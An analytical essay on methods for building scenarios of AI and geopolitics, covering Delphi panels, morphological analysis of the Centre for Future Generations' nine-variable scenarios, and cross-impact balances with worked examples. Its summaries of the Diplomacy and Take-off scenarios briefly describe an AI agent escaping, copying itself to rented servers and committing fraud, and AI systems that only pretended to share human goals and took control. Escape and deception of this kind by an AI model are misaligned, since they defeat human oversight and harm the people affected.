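Opinions usually converge over the rounds, but convergence alone doesn't show whether the panellists persuaded one another or just conformed. NISTEP, Japan's science and technology policy institute, says overall opinion converges as some respondents adopt mainstream ideas. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, report an experiment in which participants were more likely to move towards the group's view when they learned that more than 75% of the group agreed. They also say that one reason an expert might go along with a majority is wanting the survey to end. Rowe and Wright recommend stopping once the answers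 are stable, and consider it a mistake to add rounds to force a consensus.

Gerlich sought a "robust consensus" but doesn't report what level of agreement counted as one, how many of the 30 experts completed each round, or how far apart their final answers were. An average of 90% could mean that all 30 said 90%, or that 24 were certain and six thought the chances were even. In the second case, a planner would want to hear from the six. Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues (2024), in *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, recommend that every Delphi study publish its definition of consensus, the number of experts in each round, the results of each round and how it handled dissent, though their guideline came out only days before the journal accepted Gerlich's article.

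Averaging experts' answers question by question can also hide the dependence between AI and geopolitics that a study of the two needs to capture. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) lists "loss of conditional nuance" among the weaknesses of consensus methods. Suppose half a panel gives both fast AI and escalating rivalry a probability of 0.9, the other half gives both 0.1, and every expert considers the two independent. The panel's averages are 0.5 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.25. But the average of the experts' own estimates for both happening is (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41. Someone who doesn't know which half to believe should treat fast AI as evidence for the first half's view, and therefore as a sign that escalation is coming.

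### Using the study as a source of links

The best feature of Gerlich's study is its breadth. It used a panel with varied expertise, as Rowe and Wright recommend, and an open first round, which they value because it lets panellists raise issues the organisers have missed. The panel's outcomes include futures in which governments drop climate policy to deal with unemployment, people lose trust in one another as they rely more on AI, and early environmental successes with AI make everyone complacent. None of these was an axis in the CFR or World Economic Forum grids. A team building a larger model could treat them as candidate links and check each one before including it.

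Yokoo and Okuwada (2012), in *Validity of foresight derived from the evaluation of past activities in Japan*, came to a similar view of Delphi surveys after comparing old Japanese ones with what had happened since. They found the surveys valuable, to varying degrees, for suggesting the direction of technological development in the distant future.

Questioning the same experts for years might reveal more about the links between AI and geopolitics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI from 2014 to 2024. It also describes a different approach, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same group repeatedly and tracks how each member's beliefs change. If its members also forecast conflict, and raised those forecasts whenever AI advanced faster than they expected,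 that would be some evidence that they think the two are connected.

A panel, like the CFR survey, could also ask directly for conditional probabilities. Suppose Gerlich's experts put the probability of unrest at 65% with mass unemployment and 20% without it. Given a 90% probability of mass unemployment, the overall probability of unrest has to be 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 60.5%. If the same experts had said 75% overall, they would have to change at least one of their answers. Rowe and Wright say researchers still disagree about whether splitting judgments up like this is worthwhile, and suggest showing experts their inconsistencies so they can resolve them.

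Gerlich's two chains contain roughly 35 outcomes, with almost 1,200 possible directed links between them. Each link is a separate question, so a team that wants to examine them all has to start with far fewer variables.

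## Nine variables and 512 combinations: the Centre for Future Generations scenarios

Gerlich's outcomes were too numerous to link pair by pair, and the two grids had room for only two variables each. *Morphological analysis* suits problems between these two sizes. A team lists its variables and their possible states, writes out every combination, and strikes out those it judges impossible or implausible. It then builds scenarios from the rest. Norwegian security planners have used the method, and so has the British Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2024).

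The team can judge pairs of states instead of reading through all 512 combinations. Nine variables form 36 pairs, and if each variable has two states, each pair of variables can turn out in four ways, which gives 144 pairs of states to judge. Ruling out one pair of states removes every combination that contains it, which is a quarter of the total.

In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) used this method to build five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The work ran from August 2024 to April 2025.

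### Choosing the nine

The team started with 25 candidate parameters, its word for variables (the published list has 22). Each had to matter for large decisions, such as where to put billions in AI investment or what to include in an international agreement. The team then kept those that were as causally independent of one another as possible. It dropped ten as too far "upstream", meaning that they mainly influence AI's path through other variables, and three, including job losses, as too far "downstream". Centre for Future Generations defines the nine core parameters roughly as follows:

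| Variable | What counts as "yes" |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably do common workplace tasks of more than five steps |
| Automated AI R&D | AI agents can speed up the whole of AI research and development at least threefold |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards on closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | A known method keeps AI systems to their developers' goals even when humans can no longer judge the systems' work accurately |
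| Narrow US lead over China | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched big projects (over $10 billion, for example) to win a decisive strategic advantage through AI |
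| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, adopt binding limits on the development of advanced AI |

Selecting variables for independence makes it harder to study how AI and geopolitics affect each other, though it is sensible for counting combinations. If two variables always moved together, half of their combinations would never occur. The selected variables are still not fully independent. By the Centre's own account, misuse can change the odds of an arms race or a treaty, and open-weight models limit how far ahead any one developer can get.

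The biggest omission is Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. The team classified a Chinese invasion or blockade as an upstream cause and left it out of the nine variables. The Centre expects that such a disruption would slow the growth of computing power and make a US–China arms race more likely, so the same event would slow automated AI R&D while increasing rivalry. It also thinks that China might attack as a last resort if it feared falling behind in AI. That would create a feedback loop in which American progress raises the risk of an attack that would slow that progress.

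Export controls feed into the same loop. Taiwan's chip industry has historically deterred war because so many economies depend on it, an effect known as the "Silicon Shield". In its background evidence, the Centre for Future Generations warns that the controls may weaken this shield by cutting China off from Taiwan's AI chips. Adding Taiwan as a tenth variable would have doubled the combinations to 1,024. Instead, the team brought Taiwan back in when it wrote the stories.

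### From 512 combinations to 210

The team discarded combinations that it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. It doesn't publish a full list of exclusions or the number of survivors, but it gives four examples. Treating these as strict rules gives an illustrative count:

| Rule (illustrative) | Combinations it bars | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | None | – | 512 |
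| Rivalry | Escalating rivalry without automated AI R&D | 128 | 384 |
| Front-runner | Clear front-runner and narrow US lead, without a multilateral agreement | 48 | 336 |
| Alignment | Neither scalable alignment nor automated AI R&D | 56 | 280 |
| Open-weight | Powerful open-weight models without adequate guardrails | 70 | 210 |

The rules overlap, so the number of combinations each one removes depends on the order in which they are applied. The rivalry rule removes 128 if it is applied first. But dropping it and keeping the other three would leave 252 combinations, only 42 more than all four rules leave.

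The alignment rule seems backwards. The Centre reasons that AI systems are less likely to become very capable without automated AI R&D, so it matters less whether anyone has solved scalable alignment. That is a reason to ignore the alignment variable in worlds without automated R&D. Taken literally, though, the rule keeps those worlds if alignment is solved and excludes them if it isn't. Two of the five published scenarios, Plateau and Big AI, have no automated AI R&D by the Centre's definition, and neither mentions a solution to alignment, so the literal rule would have excluded both. The team presumably merged the solved and unsolved versions of each world and worded the rule badly. Merging them also gives 280 combinations.

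The open-weight rule has a similar problem. The Centre says it left out worlds with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, to concentrate on the dangerous cases. But the combination it lists for exclusion is open-weight models with *inadequate* guardrails, which are the dangerous cases. Correcting the rule would still leave 210 combinations, but 70 of them would be different. The guardrails variable is also an awkward measure of how people misuse open models, because it covers closed models and biological design tools.

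The Centre also says that it didn't exclude these worlds for being unlikely, so a combination's absence doesn't mean the team thought it impossible.

### Can a Chinese developer be in front?

The front-runner rule depends on what a "narrow US lead" means, and the methodology page contradicts itself on this. The definition is a lead of *less* than a year. The passage on elimination describes the same variable as a lead of *at least* a year. The definition is also unclear about whether an American developer that is behind its Chinese rival counts as "less than a year ahead". Each reading removes 48 combinations, but they describe different worlds:

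| Meaning of "narrow US lead" | Front-runners that the rule bars when there is no agreement |
|---|---|
| Less than a year ahead, or behind | Any that is not American, including a Chinese one |
| Ahead, but by less than a year | Only one that is neither American nor Chinese |
| At least a year ahead | Only an American one |

The top row is probably the most natural reading of the definition as written. An American front-runner is by definition at least a year ahead of everyone, including Chinese developers, so it can't also have a narrow lead over them. The rule can therefore only remove worlds with a front-runner from another country. It removes a world in which a Chinese developer leads by a year and no treaty exists, although nothing about that world is contradictory.

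On the middle reading, the Chinese-led world survives, but it has the same code as the American-led one, because both have a clear front-runner and no narrow US lead. Being unable to tell these two worlds apart is a serious defect in a project about geopolitics.

The Centre's stated reason fits the bottom row best. It argues that because companies currently lead AI development, a year-long American lead over China and a clear front-runner can't coexist without an international agreement. The Centre may be assuming that several American companies would stay close together. That plausibly describes recent years, but it is too strong as a rule because one company could pull ahead of the others.

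None of the ten published endings has a Chinese developer a year ahead. Such a lead would be a big change from the present. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. That gap is a narrow US lead under the definition in the Centre's list, but not under the one in its elimination passage.

### Five scenarios with ten endings

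The team grouped the surviving combinations into about ten narratives. It merged variants when changing one more variable would not alter the story in a way that mattered to policymakers. For example, it built its story of US–China escalation on automated AI R&D, a narrow US lead and no treaty. Of the 210 combinations in the illustrative count, 12 have these features along with escalating rivalry. All 12 became one scenario, although they differ on other variables, such as whether scalable alignment exists or whether powerful models are open.

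After revisions, the ten narratives became five scenarios with two endings each, which the Centre for Future Generations published in *The future of AI*. In Plateau, AI runs into technical limits, and cheap open models spread. This leads to either a calm period of useful, modest AI or a wave of automated hacking. In Big AI, a few American companies dominate the market with capable agents. Europe either builds a competitive alternative or ends up at the companies' mercy.

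In the Diplomacy scenario, an AI agent called Nova accidentally gets loose in late 2027, copies itself to rented servers and makes about $140,000, mostly by fraud. The shock prompts governments to cooperate, which leads either to a global licensing system or to a shaky pause that both powers start to loosen in 2031. In Take-off, AI systems automate their own development and run entire organisations by 2030. People either end up prosperous but no longer really in charge, or lose control to systems that had only pretended to share their goals.

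Özcan and colleagues build the scenarios from nine variables but present them on a grid with two axes, the speed of AI progress and how concentrated its development is. They acknowledge that the axes are "not precisely defined" and that the scenarios' positions are approximate. Neither axis is geopolitical, so the grid doesn't show the main difference between Diplomacy and Arms Race, which is whether the great powers cooperate.

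### The Arms Race story

Arms Race, the fifth scenario, begins in 2025, with a trade war worsening and intelligence agencies using the newest AI models for hacking. In mid-2026 the leading American company, the fictional FrontierAI, shows the National Security Council a model that finds unknown software flaws by itself. The president fears that China will overtake the United States and starts a secret project with the three leading AI companies in government-owned data centres.

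China soon discovers the project. It merges its own AI companies into a state consortium, stops them from publishing their models, and orders its top chipmaker to put AI chips first. Export controls still leave it short of computing power, so in 2027 it steals FrontierAI's models with an insider's help. Washington responds by blocking European companies from selling chipmaking tools and spare parts to China. By June 2027 China has caught up, but it struggles to run the stolen models efficiently on its own hardware.

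From late 2027, AI agents dramatically speed up the American project. A US cyberattack in February 2028 sets China back by a month. Chinese leaders fear that superhuman AI could give the United States an unassailable military advantage, perhaps even against nuclear weapons. In July they propose a pause on military AI, tied to China's actions around Taiwan, but Washington refuses because neither side could verify it. A month later, China either invades or blockades Taiwan. The invasion starts a war fought largely by automated systems. The blockade leads to a nuclear standoff and then an uneasy truce, with outside inspectors in the data centres.

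This story has far more interdependence than the combination of variable values behind it. AI progress causes alarm, alarm leads to government projects and theft, and the resulting sanctions and sabotage affect AI progress. The Centre also chose its estimates of computing power to match the story, so they can't be used to check it. Computing power initially grows 3.25-fold a year in both Arms Race and Diplomacy, then grows more slowly in the war ending because the invasion disrupts supply chains.

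### Does state rivalry wait for automated research?

The rivalry rule allows state rivalry to escalate only in worlds with automated AI R&D. The Centre argues that AI would probably not become a national security priority without the exponential gains from such automation. It also expects that if progress were slow, governments wouldn't feel enough urgency to nationalise AI laboratories, even partly.

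The Arms Race story doesn't follow this order. Both state projects start in the second half of 2026, after a breakthrough in hacking, and research accelerates dramatically about a year later, partly because the American project has pooled the ideas of three companies. The finished scenario still satisfies the rule because a combination lists the variables' states without dates, so rivalry followed by automation gets the same code as the reverse. But for about a year before research accelerates, the story appears to describe a world that the rule excludes.

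Events in 2026 are mixed evidence for the rule. They would contradict it if both governments had escalated before AI had sped up research threefold. That threshold is a problem, because a twofold speed-up would count as "no", the same as no speed-up at all. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, made a similar criticism of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic, which it said overlooked the possibility that research accelerates substantially before it is fully automated.

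On the rivalry side, China would easily pass the $10 billion mark if its plans go ahead. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) describes a draft five-year plan for a national network of AI data centres that would run on 80% domestic technology. Government borrowing would supply most of the money, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in *China planeia avançar com 295 mil milhões para construção de centros* (Pires, 2026).

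The American government spends much less. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* puts federal AI contracts at over $7 billion in 2026, while private investment approached $300 billion in 2025. The Centre would also accept a "far-reaching public-private partnership" in place of the $10 billion, but it is debatable whether the United States has one.

The purpose of the spending also matters, because the definition requires a race for decisive strategic advantage. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing toward other kinds of progress because of industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus. In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) ask how real the race is.

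So 2026 has not clearly produced the combination that the rule bars, but the reasoning behind the rule has held up less well. Washington began restricting advanced chips in 2022, without waiting for AI to automate research. Chatham House (2026) attributes a more securitised AI race partly to rising geopolitical tensions, the growth of AI with both civilian and military uses, and worries about technological dependence, none of which requires automated research. It would be more accurate to say that automated AI R&D makes rivalry more likely, but morphological analysis can't record this because it can only keep a combination or remove it.

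### What the experts changed, and why there are no probabilities

The Centre reports consulting 20 outside experts from universities, civil society and government, and deliberately invited nobody who worked in the AI industry. Its published list has 18 names, three of them its own senior fellows. The experts read a first draft in September 2024 and discussed it in November, and some sent comments as late as April 2025. The Centre calls this process Delphi-inspired, but it was closer to peer review, because the experts debated openly online instead of answering anonymously and the Centre reports no votes or averages.

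The experts' feedback most importantly changed the ending of Arms Race. The team had assumed that competition between two state-backed projects would lead to acute conflict, but some experts suggested that governments might act more cautiously and settle into a long, polarised standoff. The team kept both possibilities, as the endings Hot War and Multipolar World, which lets policymakers prepare for either. Averaging the experts' opinions would have hidden this disagreement.

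The two endings appear to share the same states on all nine variables. Neither has a broad multilateral agreement, for example, because the truce in Multipolar World is essentially a deal between two powers. None of the 512 combinations specifies whether the great powers go to war over Taiwan, which is surely one of the most important questions in the project. The answer came from the story and the experts' comments.

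The Centre considered giving the scenarios probabilities but decided against it. It wanted policymakers to take each future seriously and think about the decisions that would lead to it, without being distracted by which was more likely. The grid's advocates defend it in the same way, and the argument has the same weakness when money is limited.

It also leaves readers free to draw mistaken conclusions from the number of surviving combinations. In the illustrative count, automated AI R&D occurs in half of the original 512 combinations but in 168 of the final 210, or 80%. The share rose because two of the four rules remove only combinations without automated AI R&D, so the 80% is not an estimate of how likely it is.

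The Centre later used the scenarios to look for policies for Europe. For *AI Preparedness*, evaluators assessed more than forty options and kept twenty that they expected to perform well in all five scenarios. One is a unified capital market, which they consider critical in Big AI and Arms Race but less urgent in Plateau. None of the scenarios has a Chinese developer leading by a year, so the test can't show how the twenty options would perform in that case.

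### An earlier attempt with 15 million combinations

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, had already combined morphological analysis with expert ratings of likelihood. They used 14 variables with three or four states each, which gives 15,116,544 combinations. That is too many to sort by discussion, so they surveyed experts and sorted the combinations by computer. They received 79 responses about how likely each state was and 42 about how large its impact would be. An AI arms race scored 67 out of 100 for likelihood and 86 for impact.

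The computer averaged the ratings in each of the 1,120 pairs of compatible states and grouped pairs with similar scores into four clusters. The researchers wrote a future for each cluster. In the most dangerous, Emergence, AI capabilities leap suddenly in a non-Western country before 2042, during an arms race. Kilian and colleagues rated this future somewhat unlikely but very high in impact. The Centre's front-runner rule may have removed worlds like this.

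Averaging the likelihoods of individual states is a poor guide to which states belong together. Human-level general AI was given a likelihood of 0.51 and a takeoff driven by competition 0.55, so the pair scored 0.53. The probability of both happening can't be higher than 0.51, the likelihood of the less likely state. If the two were independent, it would be about 0.28. The average also ignores any influence between the states. A fast takeoff (0.45) and an arms race (0.67) score 0.56 together whether the experts think one causes or prevents the other.

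The study also calculates correlations between the ratings and treats them as signs of interdependence. But the researchers told respondents to judge each state independently of the rest, so the correlations, like the scatter of answers in the CFR survey, can't show what anyone believed about cause and effect. To find that out, the researchers would have had to ask about more than a thousand pairs of states. With the Centre's nine variables, there would be 144 pairs.

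## Scoring how variables promote or hinder one another: cross-impact balances

In a *cross-impact balance*, experts score how strongly each state of each variable promotes or hinders every state of the others. The scores allow for degrees, whereas morphological analysis can only keep or remove a combination. A computer then uses the scores to find the combinations whose states support one another.

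Gordon and Hayward introduced cross-impact analysis in 1968. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed the balance version in 2001, for scenarios of a liberalised electricity market, and published it in full in 2006. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) explains that the method suits political and social systems, where experts' knowledge is mostly qualitative but the links are too complex to work out by intuition.

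### Adding up the scores

Scores usually run from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes), with 0 for no influence. A scenario contains one state for each variable. To test it, the analyst calculates a total for every possible state *b* of each variable. The total is the sum of *C*(*a* → *b*), the score that state *a* gives to state *b*, over every state *a* that the scenario contains for the other variables. The scenario is consistent if each of its states has the highest total for its variable or ties for the highest.

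An illustrative example has three variables: AI progress (fast or slow), US-China relations (rivalrous or managed), and the chip trade (restricted or open).

| Influence of (illustrative) | on fast AI | on rivalry | on restricted chip trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AI | – | +1 | +1 |
| Slow AI | – | −1 | 0 |
| Rivalry | +1 | – | +3 |
| Managed relations | −1 | – | −2 |
| Restricted chip trade | −2 | +2 | – |
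| Open chip trade | +2 | −2 | – |

Opposite states receive opposite scores, so rivalry gives +1 to fast AI and −1 to slow AI. Three variables make eight combinations, with these totals:

| Combination | Fast AI | Rivalry | Restricted trade | States that lose to their opposites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, rivalry, restricted | −1 | +3 | +4 | Fast |
| Fast, rivalry, open | +3 | −1 | +4 | Rivalry, open |
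| Fast, managed, restricted | −3 | +3 | −1 | All three |
| **Fast, managed, open** | +1 | −1 | −1 | None |
| **Slow, rivalry, restricted** | −1 | +1 | +3 | None |
| Slow, rivalry, open | +3 | −3 | +3 | All three |
| Slow, managed, restricted | −3 | +1 | −2 | Managed, restricted |
| Slow, managed, open | +1 | −3 | −2 | Slow |

A negative total favors the opposite state. In the top row, rivalry adds 1 to fast AI but restricted trade subtracts 2, so the total favors slow AI and the combination fails. Only two combinations pass. One has fast AI, managed relations and free trade in chips, and the other has slow AI, rivalry and restricted trade in chips.

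Rivalry and fast AI progress promote each other directly, but no surviving scenario contains both, because rivalry also leads to restrictions that slow AI progress more than rivalry directly speeds it up. Someone striking out incompatible pairs by hand would probably have kept this one, since neither state hinders the other. Weimer-Jehle shows the same kind of indirect effect with five acquaintances who each agree, disagree or stay indifferent about a public question. Two of their 243 possible combinations of opinion are consistent. In both, Tom and Ray hold the same view, although neither listens to the other.

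Weimer-Jehle proves that multiplying all the scores for influences on one variable by the same positive number doesn't change which scenarios are consistent. This is useful for a subject that needs several kinds of expert. An AI researcher can score the influences on AI progress, and a China specialist the influences on US–China relations, without agreeing on how strong a "+2" is, as long as each uses the scale consistently for their own variable.

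### One disputed score

Suppose a critic objects that restricting the chip trade doesn't slow AI at all, and changes that score from −2 to 0. With rivalry and restricted trade, the total for fast AI then rises from −1 to +1. The slow scenario drops out, and one with fast AI, rivalry and restricted trade replaces it. The scenario with fast AI, managed relations and open trade still survives. A planner who had concluded that rivalry means slow AI would now have to conclude that AI is fast under either rivalry or managed relations. A compromise score of −1 produces a tie between fast and slow AI under rivalry and restricted trade, so all three scenarios survive.

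For ten of the twelve scores in the table, a two-point change in the wrong direction would eliminate one of the two original scenarios, so the score in this example isn't unusually sensitive.

The critic and the original scorer may agree about the facts but be scoring different years. Since China needs years to replace the lost chips, −2 could be right for 2027 and 0 for 2032. They may also have different countries in mind. If restrictions slow Chinese laboratories but do little to American ones, a single "AI progress" variable has no correct score, and the team should split it in two.

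### Where the inconsistent combinations lead

An analyst can also apply *succession* to a combination that fails, replacing its losing states with winning ones, recalculating the totals, and repeating until nothing changes. A scenario's *weight* is the number of combinations that end at it, counting the scenario itself.

The result depends on how many variables change at each step. Under the *global* rule, every variable with a losing state changes at once. In the original example, each consistent scenario then has a weight of 2, and the other four combinations end up alternating endlessly between fast AI with managed relations and restricted trade, and slow AI with rivalry and open trade. Under the *local* rule, only the variable with the largest gap between its winning and chosen states changes (or several, if they tie). Every combination then settles, giving slow AI with rivalry and restricted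 trade a weight of 5 and fast AI with managed relations and open trade a weight of 3.

The choice of rule never changes which scenarios are consistent, but it can change their weights. A reader who mistook these weights for probabilities would think the two scenarios equally likely under one rule and the slow one clearly more likely under the other.

### Energy and climate applications

Cross-impact balances are typically used in energy, climate and sustainability research, according to the *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* web page of ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart institute where Weimer-Jehle developed the method. But in *Key Learnings from an AI-based Approach for Scenario Narratives*, Hoffart, Wolf and colleagues (2026) used it to build five consistent scenarios for Europe in 2050 that link energy, geopolitics and society. The scenarios include "Fossil Revival and Instability", "Security First,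 Sustainability Second" and "Shifting Powers, Shared Goals".

AI is part of this study only as the tool Hoffart and colleagues used to turn the consistent combinations into stories. In a companion paper, *Energy Futures and Markets under Geopolitical Uncertainty*, Hoffart and Löffler translated the five scenarios into inputs for an energy model, which calculated the electricity mix, emissions and electrification rates for each. The cross-impact scores can't supply these figures, because they only rank the states of a variable against one another. Hoffart and Löffler conclude that geopolitical fragmentation raises costs and slows the reduction of carbon emissions.

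The method can also test existing storylines. *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* (Schweizer and Kriegler, 2012) applied it to those behind the emissions scenarios of the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The study found that the four main storylines varied widely in consistency, and that the set underrepresented futures with very carbon-intensive development.

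A panel could test the Centre for Future Generations' five AI scenarios in the same way. The scenarios use nine variables with two states each, so the 72 directed links between variables would need 288 scores, or 144 if opposite states receive opposite scores. The scoring would take a few days and might show whether leaving out a Chinese front-runner was justified.

### Is there a cross-impact balance for AI and geopolitics?

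Neither the European nor the climate study includes AI progress as a variable. No published cross-impact balance appears to score how AI progress and relations between the great powers affect each other, though a few come close.

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other industries, recommends cross-impact analysis to companies developing advanced AI. A company might use it to study how releasing a new model would affect its rivals' releases and funding. As an existing example, the review cites Kilian and colleagues, who studied AI progress and geopolitical races together but never asked experts whether one variable's state promotes or hinders another's.

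The Polycrisis Core Model, from the Cascade Institute in Canada, does use promote-and-hinder scores. Its 11 variables include world order, conflict and information technology, and their 45 states make 4.05 million combinations. Only 11 of these are consistent, as Homer-Dixon (2026), in *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0*, reports. Three of the most important are:

| Scenario | World order | Conflict | Information technology | Weight |
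|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illiberal blocs | Consolidated blocs | Civil and proxy wars | Unmanaged rollout | 1,674,576 |
| Mad Max | International fragmentation | Widespread non-state violence | Limited rollout | 688,451 |
| Hope Attractor | Multilateral, rules-based | Low violence | Managed rollout | 51,733 |

The technology states describe how societies introduce information technology, not how capable it becomes. Today's AI and far more powerful AI could both have an "unmanaged rollout". The cross-impact model can therefore suggest that careless technology policy and a world of rival blocs go together, but it can't show whether faster AI progress would produce either.

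It does show how the method behaves at a realistic size. The previous version used the global succession rule, while version 3.0 uses a local rule that also forbids impossible jumps between states. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) lists the previous version's scenarios, including one with the same 11 states as Illiberal blocs and a weight of 585,637. That weight has since almost tripled, and the Hope Attractor's has grown about fivefold. The team must have revised some scores too, because the energy state in Mad Max is different and a new rule alone can't change which scenarios are consistent. Whether the new rule or the revised scores changed the weights, they are a poor basis for judging how likely each future is.

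The consistent scenarios look more robust than those in the three-variable example. Homer-Dixon and colleagues defend the coarse model partly by arguing that unbiased scoring errors tend to cancel out. In the 2025 version, four of the five scenarios with the greatest weight include a tie, so changing a particular score by one point would eliminate any one of them. But the four form two pairs, and the scenarios in each pair differ only in how much the climate warms. Breaking the tie would remove one scenario in a pair and leave the other, which has the same world order and the same wars. This supports the defence for random errors, but a bias that the whole team shares, such as too much pessimism about democracy, would not cancel out.

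### Asking a language model for the scores

The Polycrisis Core Model requires 1,832 scores, one in each direction for every pair of states. A panel that spent ten minutes on each of the 110 links between variables would need more than 18 hours and have about 36 seconds per score. The Cascade team produced its matrix after 18 months of preliminary work, but smaller projects have to cut variables instead.

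In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) used a language model for the whole process. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview played five experts, on policy, technology, infrastructure, society and international affairs, who discussed Germany's energy transition to 2050. The simulated experts chose 15 variables with three states each, which makes more than 14 million combinations and requires 1,890 scores. They had instructions to challenge each other and not to agree too quickly, but they had to settle on one answer for each item. The transcripts of the project's workshops run to more than 250,000 words, and readers can look up the argument for any score.

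The panel also gave every score a confidence level from 1 to 5. The researchers then ran 10,000 simulations in which the scores varied around the agreed values. The standard deviation was 0.2 points for the highest confidence and 1.5 for the lowest, and grew by half between 2025 and 2050. This is a good way to handle a dispute like the one about chip restrictions. If the −2 in the earlier example had the lowest confidence and the other scores stayed fixed, then with normally distributed draws, fast AI would replace slow AI in the rivalry scenario about a quarter of the time. With the highest confidence, it would almost never do so. (This calculation is illustrative.)

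Recording confidence separately from the score also avoids a confusion in the Polycrisis Core Model, whose scores represent confidence in an effect. In that model, a weak effect that everyone is sure about can score +3 and outweigh a strong effect that is only likely. A zero is also ambiguous, because the team used it for both "no influence" and "we can't tell".

Ross and Ross don't compare their simulated panel's scores with those of human experts, so we don't know how well the two would agree. Evidence from other kinds of estimates is mixed. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a panel simulated by GPT-5.1 estimated how likely people with AI help were to develop working malware. Its estimates differed from one human panel's by an average of 5 percentage points, a smaller gap than the one between two human panels. But on one task the language models estimated 51–61%, while the humans estimated 30–39%.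 *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) found that all five models it tested rated cybersecurity risks significantly lower than senior and specialist human experts did. Neither study tested cross-impact scores. A rating of how much rivalry promotes chip restrictions is also harder to check than an estimate of whether somebody can write malware.

Agreement among the five simulated experts is weak evidence because they are all the same model. If that model has learned a mistaken view of how Beijing reacts to sanctions, every expert probably shares it. Ross and Ross mention using a different AI model for each expert, which should help, though models trained on much the same text may still share errors.

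The German study also has a problem that would matter more for AI and geopolitics. The panel made policy strictness a "cyclic" variable, which changes between periods at random, with agreed probabilities, and the cross-impact scores can't change the result. The panel had also scored a feedback from emissions to policy, judging that poor results tighten policy more than good results relax it. As Ross and Ross describe the procedure, that feedback can't affect policy in the simulation. In the pathway the simulated stakeholders selected, policy finally becomes strict in 2045 because of a random draw. A team that treated US–China relations this way would lose the feedback from AI to geopolitics that it had set out to study.

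### Probabilities

A consistent scenario isn't necessarily a probable one. Homer-Dixon and colleagues describe their consistent scenarios as "the world's most probable futures", because self-reinforcing states can persist. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the calculation doesn't establish it. A stable state may be very hard to reach, and the world may stay in an unstable one for decades if the forces against it are weak.

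Risk assessors want estimates that may be too high but never too low. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) argues that versions of cross-impact analysis without probabilities are problematic for this purpose. The example entirely discards the combination of fast AI, rivalry and restricted trade, but if that combination is the dangerous one, a 10% chance of it would justify a good deal of preparation.

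The 2022 paper develops a probabilistic version that accepts several kinds of statement about outcomes and their dependencies. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* likewise advises companies to ask experts for probabilities instead of scores. Homer-Dixon would answer that experts on large social systems mostly know things like "if X happens, I have medium confidence that Y will", and that the method can use such knowledge as it is. Turning it into a probability of 0.62 adds precision that the expert doesn't have. This is a fair defence of using scores, but not of interpreting the results as probabilities. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* found no empirical studies of whether cross-impact analysis makes forecasts more accurate.

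### Links among three variables

Cross-impact balances can represent an effect that needs two causes at once, even though each score covers only one pair of states. For instance, Chinese laboratories might fall far behind only if they lose access to foreign chips *and* can no longer train on the answers of American models. To represent this, each of these two routes gives +1 to "far behind" if it is closed and −2 if it is open, with opposite scores for "keeping up". If both routes are closed, the total for "far behind" is +2. If either is open, the total is −1 or lower, and the laboratories keep up.

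Weimer-Jehle uses a similar construction to prove that cross-impact balances can represent any system with a finite number of states. More complicated dependencies may need extra variables and therefore more scores. Ross and Ross instead let a score change when a condition holds. In their model, fast permitting does more for the electricity grid if public acceptance is also high.

### Time and transitions

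A standard cross-impact balance uses a single set of scores for the whole period, so it can't include both the 2027 and 2032 answers on chip restrictions. Zhao (2023), in *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans*, proposes preparing a separate matrix for each period at the start, finding the consistent scenarios for each period, and linking those with the greatest weight into a chain. Three periods would triple the number of scores, and Zhao calls preparing the matrices the most onerous step. The chain can also jump from an extremely good scenario to an extremely bad one in the next period, because nothing in the basic procedure makes one period's scenario depend on the previous one. Zhao suggests filtering the results with extra weights or an expert vote, but this brings back some of the free judgment that the calculation was supposed to limit.

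An older approach, dynamic cross-impact balances, builds a new matrix only when a variable crosses a threshold. It keeps the periods connected, but experts may have to return for each new round because nobody knows in advance which thresholds the scenarios will cross.

Succession can be used to study the order in which variables change with less effort. Weimer-Jehle describes a rule for variables that react at different speeds, in which the analyst sorts them from fastest to slowest and always changes the first one that has a losing state. Suppose, for illustration, that the starting combination is fast AI, managed relations and restricted trade. If trade policy reacts first, governments lift the restrictions, which gives the consistent scenario of fast AI, managed relations and open trade. Under the local rule, AI slows and relations worsen before trade policy can respond, which gives slow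 AI, rivalry and restrictions. So the same starting point can lead to opposite futures depending on which institutions react fastest. However, the steps have no set length, so one could stand for a month or a decade.

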